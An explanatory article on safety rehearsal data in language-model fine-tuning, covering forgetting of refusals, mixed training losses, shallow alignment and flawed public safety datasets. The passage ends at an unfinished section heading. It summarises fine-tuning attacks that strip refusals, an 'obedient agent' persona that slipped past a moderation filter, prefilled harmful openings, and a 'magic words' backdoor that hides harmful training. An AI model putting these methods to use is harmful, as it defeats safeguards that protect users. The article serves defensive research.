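# What Makes Safety Rehearsal Data Effective During Fine-Tuning

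## What is safety rehearsal, and why does fine-tuning call for it?

Safety rehearsal means mixing a small number of safety examples into the data used to fine-tune a language model, so that the model keeps its safe behaviour. Each example pairs a prompt, usually a harmful request, with a safe answer, usually a refusal. The technique is also called replay or safety data mixing. Developers use it because fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can make a model start answering harmful requests it used to refuse.

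### Fine-tuning, refusals and forgetting

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer first sets by training the model on a vast body of text. After this training, the model can continue text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. Developers train it to do both in a later stage called alignment training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on written demonstrations, which can include harmful requests answered with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta used in much of the research, was trained with both methods.

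Supervised fine-tuning applies instruction tuning to a customer's own data. The customer collects prompts and the answers the model should give, and a training program adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make those answers more probable. The amount of data varies widely. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, recommends starting with 50 demonstrations, while *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises thousands to tens of thousands per task.

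Changing every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers instead train a small add-on called an adapter. Most of the studies here use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W, with a fixed scaling factor on BA. In a model with 7 billion weights, one such matrix may hold 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. An adapter of rank 4 (the narrow dimension of B and A) trains 32,768 numbers instead.

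Training even a small adapter can greatly weaken a model's refusals. The most likely reason is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. Both skills depend on the same weights, and ordinary fine-tuning rewards only the new answers, so nothing in the procedure prevents changes that also weaken refusals.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested this explanation with LoRA on a small Llama model. They fine-tuned it on two general-purpose question sets, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Harmfulness rose much less with the self-written answers, and on one question set it fell at first. Training was otherwise the same, so the novelty of the original answers must account for most of the harm. That fits forgetting,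 but it doesn't show whether the content or the format of the new answers matters more.

### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). With Alpaca, the share of answers graded 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. With Dolly, it rose to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama.

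In every run on harmless data, safety declined more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the decline worse. Besides forgetting, Qi and colleagues suggested that the inherent tension between helpfulness and harmlessness may be a cause, since fine-tuning on data that reward only helpfulness may make a model less likely to refuse requests in general.

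They also trained on data meant to do harm. Training on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Another ten examples contained nothing toxic, but trained the model to present itself as an "absolutely obedient agent" and to open its answers with a promise to comply. After ten epochs, the rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of these ten examples.

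Harmless and harmful fine-tuning data pose different problems for rehearsal. When the data are harmless, the developer wants a safe model, and the safety examples only have to preserve behavior that the data don't directly train against. When the data contain harmful examples, through malice or poor filtering, the safety examples compete with others that teach the opposite response to similar prompts. If the attacker is the one training the model, rehearsal can help only when someone else, such as the company running a fine-tuning service, controls the data mixture, because an attacker who has the weights can leave the safety examples out.

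### The first recipe

Most early experiments take their safety examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The team drew 2,000 questions at random from a collection that the AI company Anthropic had assembled by paying people to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write safe answers, mostly refusals, and to reword each question as a command, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. They reviewed the answers by hand but conceded that some might not fit the reworded prompts perfectly. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), who reused the released set in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, give its size as 2,483, which is more than the 2,000 reported in the original paper.

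Bianchi and colleagues then added between 100 and 2,000 of these safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained three models with LoRA for four epochs. Without safety examples, Meta's LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the team checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the mixture) were enough to cut it substantially. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000. However, with 2,000 safety examples, the model refused many harmless requests. Training on the original questions also protected less well against harmful commands than training on commands did.

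The LLaMA models in this experiment had never had safety training, so the result shows that a few hundred examples can teach refusal during instruction tuning, but not whether they can preserve it in a model that already refuses. Qi and colleagues tested this by mixing the same safety data into the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 graded 5, with the number of safety examples in brackets.

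| Fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | No safety examples | Small dose | Medium dose | Large dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Rehearsal improved safety in every row of the table but never fully restored it. On Alpaca, the benefit stopped growing while the harmfulness rate was still about four times what it had been before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the training method, because imitating a few hundred refusals is a weaker form of training than the RLHF that made the original model safe. They tried only one source of safety data, so their test cannot rule out that these particular examples were a poor match for this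 model.

They also showed that an attacker can use safety examples to hide the effects of harmful training. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, each with three "magic words" added to the request, together with 100 ordinary safety examples. On plain harmful prompts, the model looked almost as safe as the original, with a harmfulness rate of 4.2%, but the rate was 63.3% when the prompts included the magic words.

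### The mixed training loss

Training programs work by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from giving the desired answers. Rehearsal adds a second term to it:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i), \qquad L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(s_j \mid h_j)$$

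Here θ is the set of weights being trained. The task data consist of n prompts xᵢ with desired answers aᵢ, and the safety data consist of m prompts hⱼ with safe answers sⱼ. p_θ(a | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives answer a to prompt x. The logarithm of this probability is zero when the model is certain to give that answer and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the minus sign makes each loss large when the desired answers are improbable. λ (lambda) sets how much the safety loss counts, and setting it to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

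Most developers never choose λ directly. They pool the two datasets and train on the result, which determines λ. If every example counts equally, λ equals m/n. With 500 safety examples and 20,000 task examples, λ is 0.025 and the mixing ratio, m/(n + m), is 2.4%. Answer length also matters because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a three-paragraph safe answer contributes many more terms to the loss than a one-line refusal.

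### How researchers measure the outcome

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. A lower ASR means a safer model. Papers differ on what counts as harmful. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 graded it 5 out of 5. Qi and colleagues call the share of such answers the harmfulness rate. Pham and colleagues used a classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe.

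The choice of test prompts can affect the measured ASR more than the choice of judge. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found an ASR of 0.26% on a widely used list of harmful requests. On a list they compiled from categories where safety tends to fail after fine-tuning, the same models reached 11.00%, up from 2.75% before fine-tuning.

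Graded harmfulness scores average the severity of the answers instead of counting those over a threshold. The scales differ between papers, so a score of 1 is the least harmful score on Qi and colleagues' scale of 1 to 5 but indicates some harm on the scale of 0 to 4 that Bianchi and colleagues trained a small model to use. Severity should be measured separately from compliance because a model can comply with a request without producing anything dangerous. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use on a relative, one fine-tuned model replied with a bland remark about the economy and another with a list of obscenities, and the automatic judge marked both as having fulfilled the request.

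A model that refuses everything would have a perfect ASR of 0%, so researchers also measure over-refusal and task accuracy. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. It is usually tested with XSTest, a set of innocent prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Task accuracy is how well the model does the job it was fine-tuned for. Without this measure, a defence that merely stops the model from learning would look successful. In the GSM8K experiment, task accuracy rose from 20.32% to 33.39%.

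### How noisy the measurements are

Fraser and colleagues measured how much these scores vary when nothing of substance changes. They fine-tuned two small open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on Dolly and on an equally large sample of Alpaca. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control things like the order of the data, and tested the models on 440 harmful prompts. In the most extreme case, the 1-billion model after four epochs on Dolly complied with 73% of the prompts with one seed and 82% with another, a net difference of about 40 prompts.

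Testing the same model twice also gave different results at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model's choice of words partly random. Fine-tuned models varied more from test to test than the originals did. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average harmfulness for the Llama models, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with a single run could have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no visible difference for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model.

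Despite all this, the main finding held. Fine-tuning on the original Dolly and Alpaca answers raised harmfulness in every combination of model and dataset. Small differences between defences are less reliable, and a gap of less than about ten points between single runs may be due to chance, at least when ASR is high and the model is small. The margin narrows as models get safer. In Pham and colleagues' repeated runs with randomly chosen safety examples, the uncertainty was ±3.67 points at an ASR of 27.39%, but only ±0.88 points at 7.12%. By this standard, the fall from 31.8% to 19.7% in the Alpaca row of the table is probably real, while the rise to 22.1% when the dose doubled is too small to mean much.

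### What fine-tuning services disclose

Qi and colleagues suggested that companies selling fine-tuning could add mandatory safety data to every customer's training set. No provider appears to have published the safety examples it mixes in. Amazon has come closest with Nova Forge, which lets customers blend their own data with Amazon's, including data from a category called "rai", for responsible AI. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) announced the service as generally available in December 2025. In a sample recipe for text, customer data makes up half of the mixture, and the "rai" category makes up 1% of the other half, or 0.5% of the total. The examples remain proprietary. Mixing is optional, and AWS advises customers who care only about their own task to fine-tune the finished model without it.

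OpenAI and Microsoft describe filters and tests instead. When it launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI said in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* that it screened customers' training data for unsafe content. It also tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks models that fail too often. Microsoft checks both the training data and the resulting model on its Azure service.

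These descriptions may be incomplete. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca, it became less harmful, whereas the open models became more harmful. They suspect extra safeguards during training or use, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI adds hidden safety examples or filters the answers. Researchers now have less opportunity to find out because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages and has accepted no training jobs from organizations new to the service since May 2026.

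## How does a safety example keep a refusal in place?

Each time a safety example comes up during fine-tuning, it trains the model towards the safe answer. The update is smaller when the model already gives that answer a high probability, so an example the model has mastered has almost no effect until fine-tuning starts to make the refusal less likely.

### The pull of one example

At each position in an answer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, z, into probabilities:

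$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the safety example has token c at that position, the loss there (the cross-entropy loss) is

$$\ell = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the scores gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for every other token } k$$

Because training moves against the gradient, the example pushes the correct token's score up with strength 1 − p_c and each rival token's score down with strength equal to that token's probability. The table shows these strengths for a refusal token such as "cannot".

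| Probability of the refusal token | Loss | Upward pull on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

Suppose the starting model gives a token in the refusal a probability of 0.99. The safety example barely affects the first training steps, but if the task data lower that probability to 0.70, the example's training signal becomes thirty times as strong. If the starting model fails an example, giving the token a probability of only 0.10, the signal is strong from the first step.

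A simplified case shows where the drift stops. Suppose the task data pushes the refusal token's score down with constant strength g, while the safety example, weighted by λ, pushes it up with strength λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The two balance at p = 1 − g/λ. If λ is 0.025, as with the 500 safety examples in the earlier calculation, and g is 0.0025, the probability settles at 0.90. Doubling the number of safety examples raises it to 0.95. If g is larger than λ, the two never balance and the refusal disappears. On this account, rehearsal with mastered examples limits the damage but can't prevent it entirely, because the examples have no effect until the probability drifts below 1.

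In real training, the effect of the pull on a score also depends on how strongly each weight influences that score, because the pull reaches the weights through the chain rule. Most fine-tuning uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales every step by the size of recent gradients, so the figures in the table describe an example's share of a step better than the size of the step. A safety example helps preserve refusals of other harmful prompts only to the extent that those refusals depend on the same weights.

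*An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*, by Bai, Yeh and colleagues, describes a general-purpose rehearsal method that follows the same logic. It prioritizes "collateral damage", meaning examples that the earlier model got right and the newly trained one gets wrong. These examples now pull harder on the model than they did when it had mastered them.

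### Refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens

The first few tokens of a refusal matter most. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The base model, which has had no alignment training, answered the same instructions harmfully 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma 7B base model, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that a refusal rarely turns into compliance, so alignment training can make a model look safe just by making these opening words likely.

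To see whether alignment training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token along a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k) \log \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models are identical. It was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones, a pattern called shallow safety alignment. The aligned model was correspondingly easy to push into harmful answers. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and given 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

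They trace the pattern to the training data. People who write demonstrations don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the model is scored on answers it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that the scoring could penalize.

Later work has mostly accepted the finding. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats shallow alignment as a known property of current models and proposes replacing the refusal opening with an explicit assessment and decision before the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies the finding: a model's internal states still distinguish harmful from harmless content deep into an answer, even when its output no longer reflects the difference. Its experiments insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The internal states at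 those tokens separate the two kinds of content more clearly the longer the answer runs. This result fits with research that traces refusal to particular directions in a model's internal states.

### What shallow alignment means for rehearsal

Fine-tuning on harmful data affects these opening tokens most. An aligned model gives openings such as "Sure, here is" a very low probability after a harmful request, so by the gradient formula, a training example that contains one produces a nearly full-strength gradient there. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found the largest losses and gradients at the first few positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and reached 87.9% after six. Safety examples that the model has already mastered produce almost no gradient at the start of fine-tuning, so at first they do little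 to counter the harmful examples.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the opening of a refusal. In the same paper, ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, a dialogue summarization dataset, raised the Llama model's ASR from 1.5% to 23.4%. The team repeated the training with a penalty that strongly discouraged changes at the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged later ones. ASR was then 3.2%, and the summary score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. Most of the safety loss on this task therefore seems to come from changes at the opening tokens. There is no such evidence for Gemma, because ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum hardly changed its ASR.

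A few hundred safety examples can have a large effect, possibly because many refusals begin with the same few phrases, so the model doesn't have to learn a separate response to every kind of harm. These shared openings probably also contribute to over-refusal, because training that makes "I cannot" more likely after a harmful prompt can also make it more likely after a harmless one with similar wording.

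However, ordinary refusals protect only the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues therefore built 256 "safety recovery examples". Each has a harmful request and a refusal, and half the time the training program inserts the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer between them, so the model learns to break off and refuse. They mixed these examples with harmless Alpaca instructions answered by the starting model. After training, ASR fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when five harmful tokens were supplied at the start of the answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40 tokens. The model also lost less safety in later fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe. General answer quality fell slightly, with the win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

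### When the original safety data are missing

The ideal rehearsal data would be the examples that originally made the model safe, but developers rarely release them. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the starting model write a substitute, both the harmful prompts and the answers. The paper gives two theorems about how good a substitute needs to be.

Let D be the distribution of prompts in the original safety data and μ(y | x) the probability of answer y to prompt x. Together they define the original data distribution C. The substitute has its own prompts D̂ and answers μ̂, which define Ĉ. In GR-SAP, μ̂ is the starting model's own output. By the first theorem,

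$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C \,\|\, \hat C) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D \,\|\, \hat D) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \hat\mu(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The gap between the two datasets equals the mismatch in their prompts plus the average mismatch in their answers to the original prompts. This is exact however the model learns, because each distribution is the probability of a prompt times the probability of an answer given that prompt. The gap is infinite if the original data contain a prompt that the substitute could never produce.

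The second theorem concerns the safety gap G, defined as the fine-tuned model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss any model could achieve on them:

$$G = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right) + O\big(\mathrm{TV}(\hat D, D)\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\mathrm{TV}(\mu, \hat\mu)]\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \hat\mu)]\big)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The O notation means "at most a constant times". For a mixing ratio r, λ equals r/(1 − r). The safety gap can therefore be large because the prompts differ from the originals, the answers differ, or the safety data carry too little weight.

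Fang and colleagues take this bound from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. The proof splits G into three differences:

1. The fine-tuned model's loss on the original data minus its loss on the substitute. This is small when the datasets are alike, provided no single answer can have an enormous loss.
2. The model's loss on the substitute minus the lowest possible loss there. Training minimizes the task loss plus λ times the safety loss, so the model would sacrifice safety only for a gain on the task. That gain is limited, which leaves at most a constant divided by λ.
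3. The lowest possible loss on the substitute minus the lowest possible loss on the original data. This again depends only on how far the two datasets differ.

### Assumptions and limits of the bound

The proof depends on three conditions. First, log-probabilities must have a lower bound, so that no answer's probability can approach zero. Chen and colleagues state only an upper bound, which every probability satisfies. Second, some setting of the weights must reproduce the original safety answers, the substitute answers and the task answers, which is doubtful for a small adapter. Third, training must reach the exact minimum of the combined loss, whereas real fine-tuning stops after a few passes through the data.

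Even under these conditions, the bound is too loose to guide the choice of a mixing ratio, so the theorem is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a guarantee. In the published proof, the first term is 2C/λ, where C is the largest possible loss on any answer. GR-SAP uses a mixing ratio of 10% by default, so λ is 1/9 and the term is 18C, but G can never exceed C under the same assumptions. The term drops below C only when safety examples make up more than two-thirds of the mixture. Tightening the proof lowers that threshold to one-half, which is still far above any ratio that developers use.

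GR-SAP's measurements only partly support the list. The team used MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1, to compare the synthetic data with the released safety data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The synthetic prompts scored 0.455 and the answers 0.646, against averages of 0.293 and 0.244 for three public safety datasets. The synthetic data is clearly closer, but 0.455 is too low to justify calling the prompt mismatch "minimal", as the paper does. The method also rewrites the starting model's unsafe answers as safe ones, which moves the answers away from the distribution in the theorem. For Llama 3, this rewriting accounts for most of the benefit.

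More weight didn't always help either. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3's share of harmful answers on one set of adversarial prompts rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the mixing ratio increased from 10% towards 30%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on loss and doesn't cover harmful answers, but it shows that we can't use the 1/λ term to predict the effect of adding data.

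### The cost to the task

Chen and colleagues also bound what rehearsal costs the task. With μ_f for the task answers, the excess task loss is at most

$$\lambda \sum_{x \text{ in both datasets}} \hat D(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \mu_f(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Only prompts that appear in both datasets contribute to the bound. If the safety data contain harmful requests and the task data contain none, the bound is zero and rehearsal doesn't reduce task performance. If the same prompt has a refusal in one dataset and a harmful answer in the other, the model can't fit both perfectly, and the combined loss is lowest when the model's probability of refusing is proportional to the weight on the refusal.

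This result assumes that the model is flexible enough to solve each prompt independently. Real networks share weights between prompts, so the bound does not account for forgetting or for refusals spreading to harmless requests.

The paper's experiments test its mathematics more than safety. The team first trained the Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, a general instruction set with answers from GPT-4, which served as the "safety" data. Rehearsing Alpaca prompts with GPT-4's answers preserved performance on Orca better than rehearsing the same prompts with an older model's answers, as the answer-mismatch term predicts. Task performance suffered less when the model was fine-tuned on code edits, which overlap little with Orca, than when it was fine-tuned on Alpaca. None of the experiments involved refusals, so they support the general claim about likeness but don't show how it applies to harmful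 requests.

The paper also analyses an alternative to rehearsal that keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the starting model's. The safety gap is then at most the starting model's gap plus that distance multiplied by a constant for how sharply safety changes near the starting weights. In the experiments, the constraint preserved the "safety" data well but allowed less learning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for Safe LoRA, which also limits weight changes. Safe LoRA made two Llama models safer on four tasks but consistently less capable, and it made a Qwen model both less safe and less capable on one task.

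### Preserving a refusal and teaching one

The starting model appears in the bound for the weight constraint but not in the bound for rehearsal, which assumes that training reaches the best possible weights wherever it starts. The rehearsal bound is therefore the same whether training preserves refusals or teaches them for the first time. In practice, the two cases differ greatly. An aligned model already gives most refusal openings a high probability, so most safety examples barely change the weights until the model begins to drift. A base model has few refusals to preserve, so nearly every example changes the weights substantially from the start.

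Two of the most useful studies of safety examples mainly concern teaching a model to refuse, rather than preserving refusals it already has. The three models that Bianchi and colleagues trained were all base models. In *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, the published version of their paper on catastrophic forgetting, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) describe their aim as preserving alignment. But they name their main model as LLaMA 2 7B and cite the base weights, not the chat version. Their main results therefore show which examples best teach refusal during instruction tuning, and the ranking could differ for a model that already refuses.

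A smaller experiment by Pham and colleagues compares the two cases. They fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 with the same number of randomly chosen safety examples. On a harmfulness scale of 0 to 4, the base model scored 2.09 with 50 examples and 1.80 with 100, while the instruction-tuned model scored 1.28 and 0.83. The instruction-tuned model was safer and improved more with the extra 50 examples. However, they included no runs without safety examples, so the results don't show how much safety survived fine-tuning and how much rehearsal added.

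Safety examples can also preserve old refusals and teach new ones in the same run. Fang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3, which gave harmful answers to 10.50% of one set of adversarial prompts before any fine-tuning. Training on GSM8K alone raised the rate to 22.88% after 7,000 steps. With GR-SAP's examples in the mixture, the rate fell below 1% by step 3,000. Preservation alone can't explain a lower rate than the starting model's, so some of the examples must have taught the model to refuse requests it used to answer. These were most likely the examples whose unsafe answers the team had rewritten.

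## Why do some public safety datasets make a model less safe?

Developers who can't get a model's original safety data often turn to public datasets, but one of the best known, BeaverTails from Peking University, can make a model less safe. In two studies from 2026, random examples from BeaverTails made most models answer more harmful requests than fine-tuning with no safety data. Examples from Aegis 2.0, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, usually made the same models safer. The most likely reason is that the BeaverTails annotators labelled any harmless response safe, whether or not it was a refusal, so many of the "safe" examples train a model to answer.

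### Two experiments with the same result

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral on seven tasks: two sets of math problems, sentence completion, commonsense reasoning, medical exam questions, programming and English-to-Chinese translation. They trained LoRA adapters for one epoch and added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 safety examples per run. They used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, to judge the answers and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over three lists of harmful requests, including those compiled by Qi and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues.

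GR-SAP, which Fang and colleagues published in March, five months before DataRx, used five of the same tasks and added a fourth model, OLMo 2. Safety examples made up 10% of the mixture, about 700 to 1,000 per run, and the peak learning rate was a hundredth of the one in DataRx. The team ran every experiment three times. They took their test prompts from four safety datasets, including BeaverTails itself, and used the WildGuard classifier to judge the answers.

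The table gives the ASR averaged over all tasks. The 1% rows come from DataRx and the 10% rows from GR-SAP.

| Model | Mixing ratio | No safety data | Random BeaverTails | Random Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1% | 20.24% | 59.23% | 7.50% |
| Llama 3 | 10% | 6.28% | 31.60% | 3.62% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1% | 19.06% | 50.08% | 13.77% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 16.41% | 42.21% | 11.78% |
| Mistral | 1% | 78.75% | 88.31% | 37.77% |
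| Mistral | 10% | 45.54% | 43.42% | 12.81% |
| OLMo 2 | 10% | 0.95% | 14.01% | 2.53% |

BeaverTails made the model less safe in six of the seven comparisons. In the GR-SAP runs, Llama 3's 25-point increase is more than ten times the standard deviation between repeats. The benefit of Aegis for the same model is less certain, because the 3.62% result has a standard deviation of about two points. Zhang and colleagues report no repeats, but the increases for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are much larger than the seed-to-seed variation that Fraser and colleagues measured. The two studies also used different learning rates, mixing ratios, test prompts and judges, so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one setup.

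The effect varies greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. When Zhang and colleagues mixed BeaverTails into WinoGrande, the commonsense reasoning task, Llama 3's ASR rose from 16.47% to 79.18%. With the translation task, its ASR barely changed, from 13.96% to 13.77%, and the other two models' ASR also changed little. The paper doesn't explain why translation was an exception. A developer would not have noticed the damage from task performance, since accuracy on WinoGrande fell by only one point.

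### What "safe" means in BeaverTails

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* for content moderation and RLHF, which need bad answers as well as good ones. They took provocative questions mainly from the Anthropic collection that Bianchi and colleagues also used. Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with weak safeguards, generated the answers at a temperature of 1.5, high enough to make them varied and sometimes strange. Annotators checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe if it posed no risk in any of them. In the larger of the two releases, 44.64% of the labels are "safe".

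A pair can pass this test without a refusal. Some questions are harmless, such as the annotation guide's example of a request for four-letter slang words, which is answered with a list of them. A factual error doesn't make a pair fail unless it concerns safety, law or morality. Under the guide, an answer to "What happened on January 6th?" can pass even if it describes an election in Ukraine. Even for harmful questions, annotators had to rank an answer with advice and legal facts as safer than a flat refusal.

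*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) gives a rough idea of how few of these answers are refusals. Its classifier marked only 19% of the harmless BeaverTails conversations as unhelpful. A refusal would normally count as unhelpful, so most of the other 81% probably answer the question. This measure is indirect because the classifier labeled helpfulness rather than refusals.

Some of the labels must also be wrong. Ji and colleagues report that annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. If annotators made independent mistakes, equally often in both directions, about one label in ten would be wrong, and about 13% of the "safe" labels would belong to unsafe pairs. A run with 70 to 100 safety examples would then include roughly 9 to 13 bad ones. Real disagreements are less random. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes many of them to borderline cases, where a different safety policy would reverse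 the label, so many of the mislabelled answers may be fairly mild.

The larger release makes it easy to keep disputed pairs by accident. It contains 333,963 labels for 99,734 different pairs, so a typical pair appears about three times. A developer who keeps every entry labelled "safe" will keep a pair that one annotator approved and two others rejected. Neither study mentions combining the labels by majority vote.

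Labels that only compare answers are even less reliable as a source of safety examples. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset related to BeaverTails, marks the safer of two answers to the same prompt. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 of these comparisons and found that 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. Using those preferred answers as safety examples would therefore mean training mostly on harmful text. The figure doesn't apply to BeaverTails, which labels each question-answer pair separately.

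### What the two studies establish about the cause

Fang and colleagues state in an appendix that they removed empty answers and everything labelled unsafe from BeaverTails before mixing it in, so their models became less safe after training on examples that annotators had labelled safe. Zhang and colleagues don't describe such a filter. Both teams blame noisy or low-quality examples, but neither counted how many of their examples were mislabelled, complied with a harmful request or had a harmless prompt. The drop in safety is well established, but the explanation is an inference from how annotators built the dataset.

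DataRx gives an example of bad safety data. Llama 3 already refused the prompt "How can I slip an insect into someone's food?", but the supposedly safe reference answer talks about a friend who enjoys eating bugs and starts to explain the easiest way to get him to try a new one. Training on this example would replace a refusal with an answer. Zhang and colleagues don't say which dataset it came from.

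The gradient formula from the previous section may explain why a few dozen such examples can do so much damage. In an aligned model, a compliant answer produces a much larger gradient than a refusal the model already produces reliably, so the compliant answers in a random sample have a disproportionate influence. Mathematics problems, by contrast, seldom resemble harmful requests and affect refusals only indirectly.

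This account also fits the fact that BeaverTails did the least harm to Mistral. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral answered 65.5% of the requests on one of the DataRx test lists, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5, so it had fewer refusals to lose.

### Why Aegis works better

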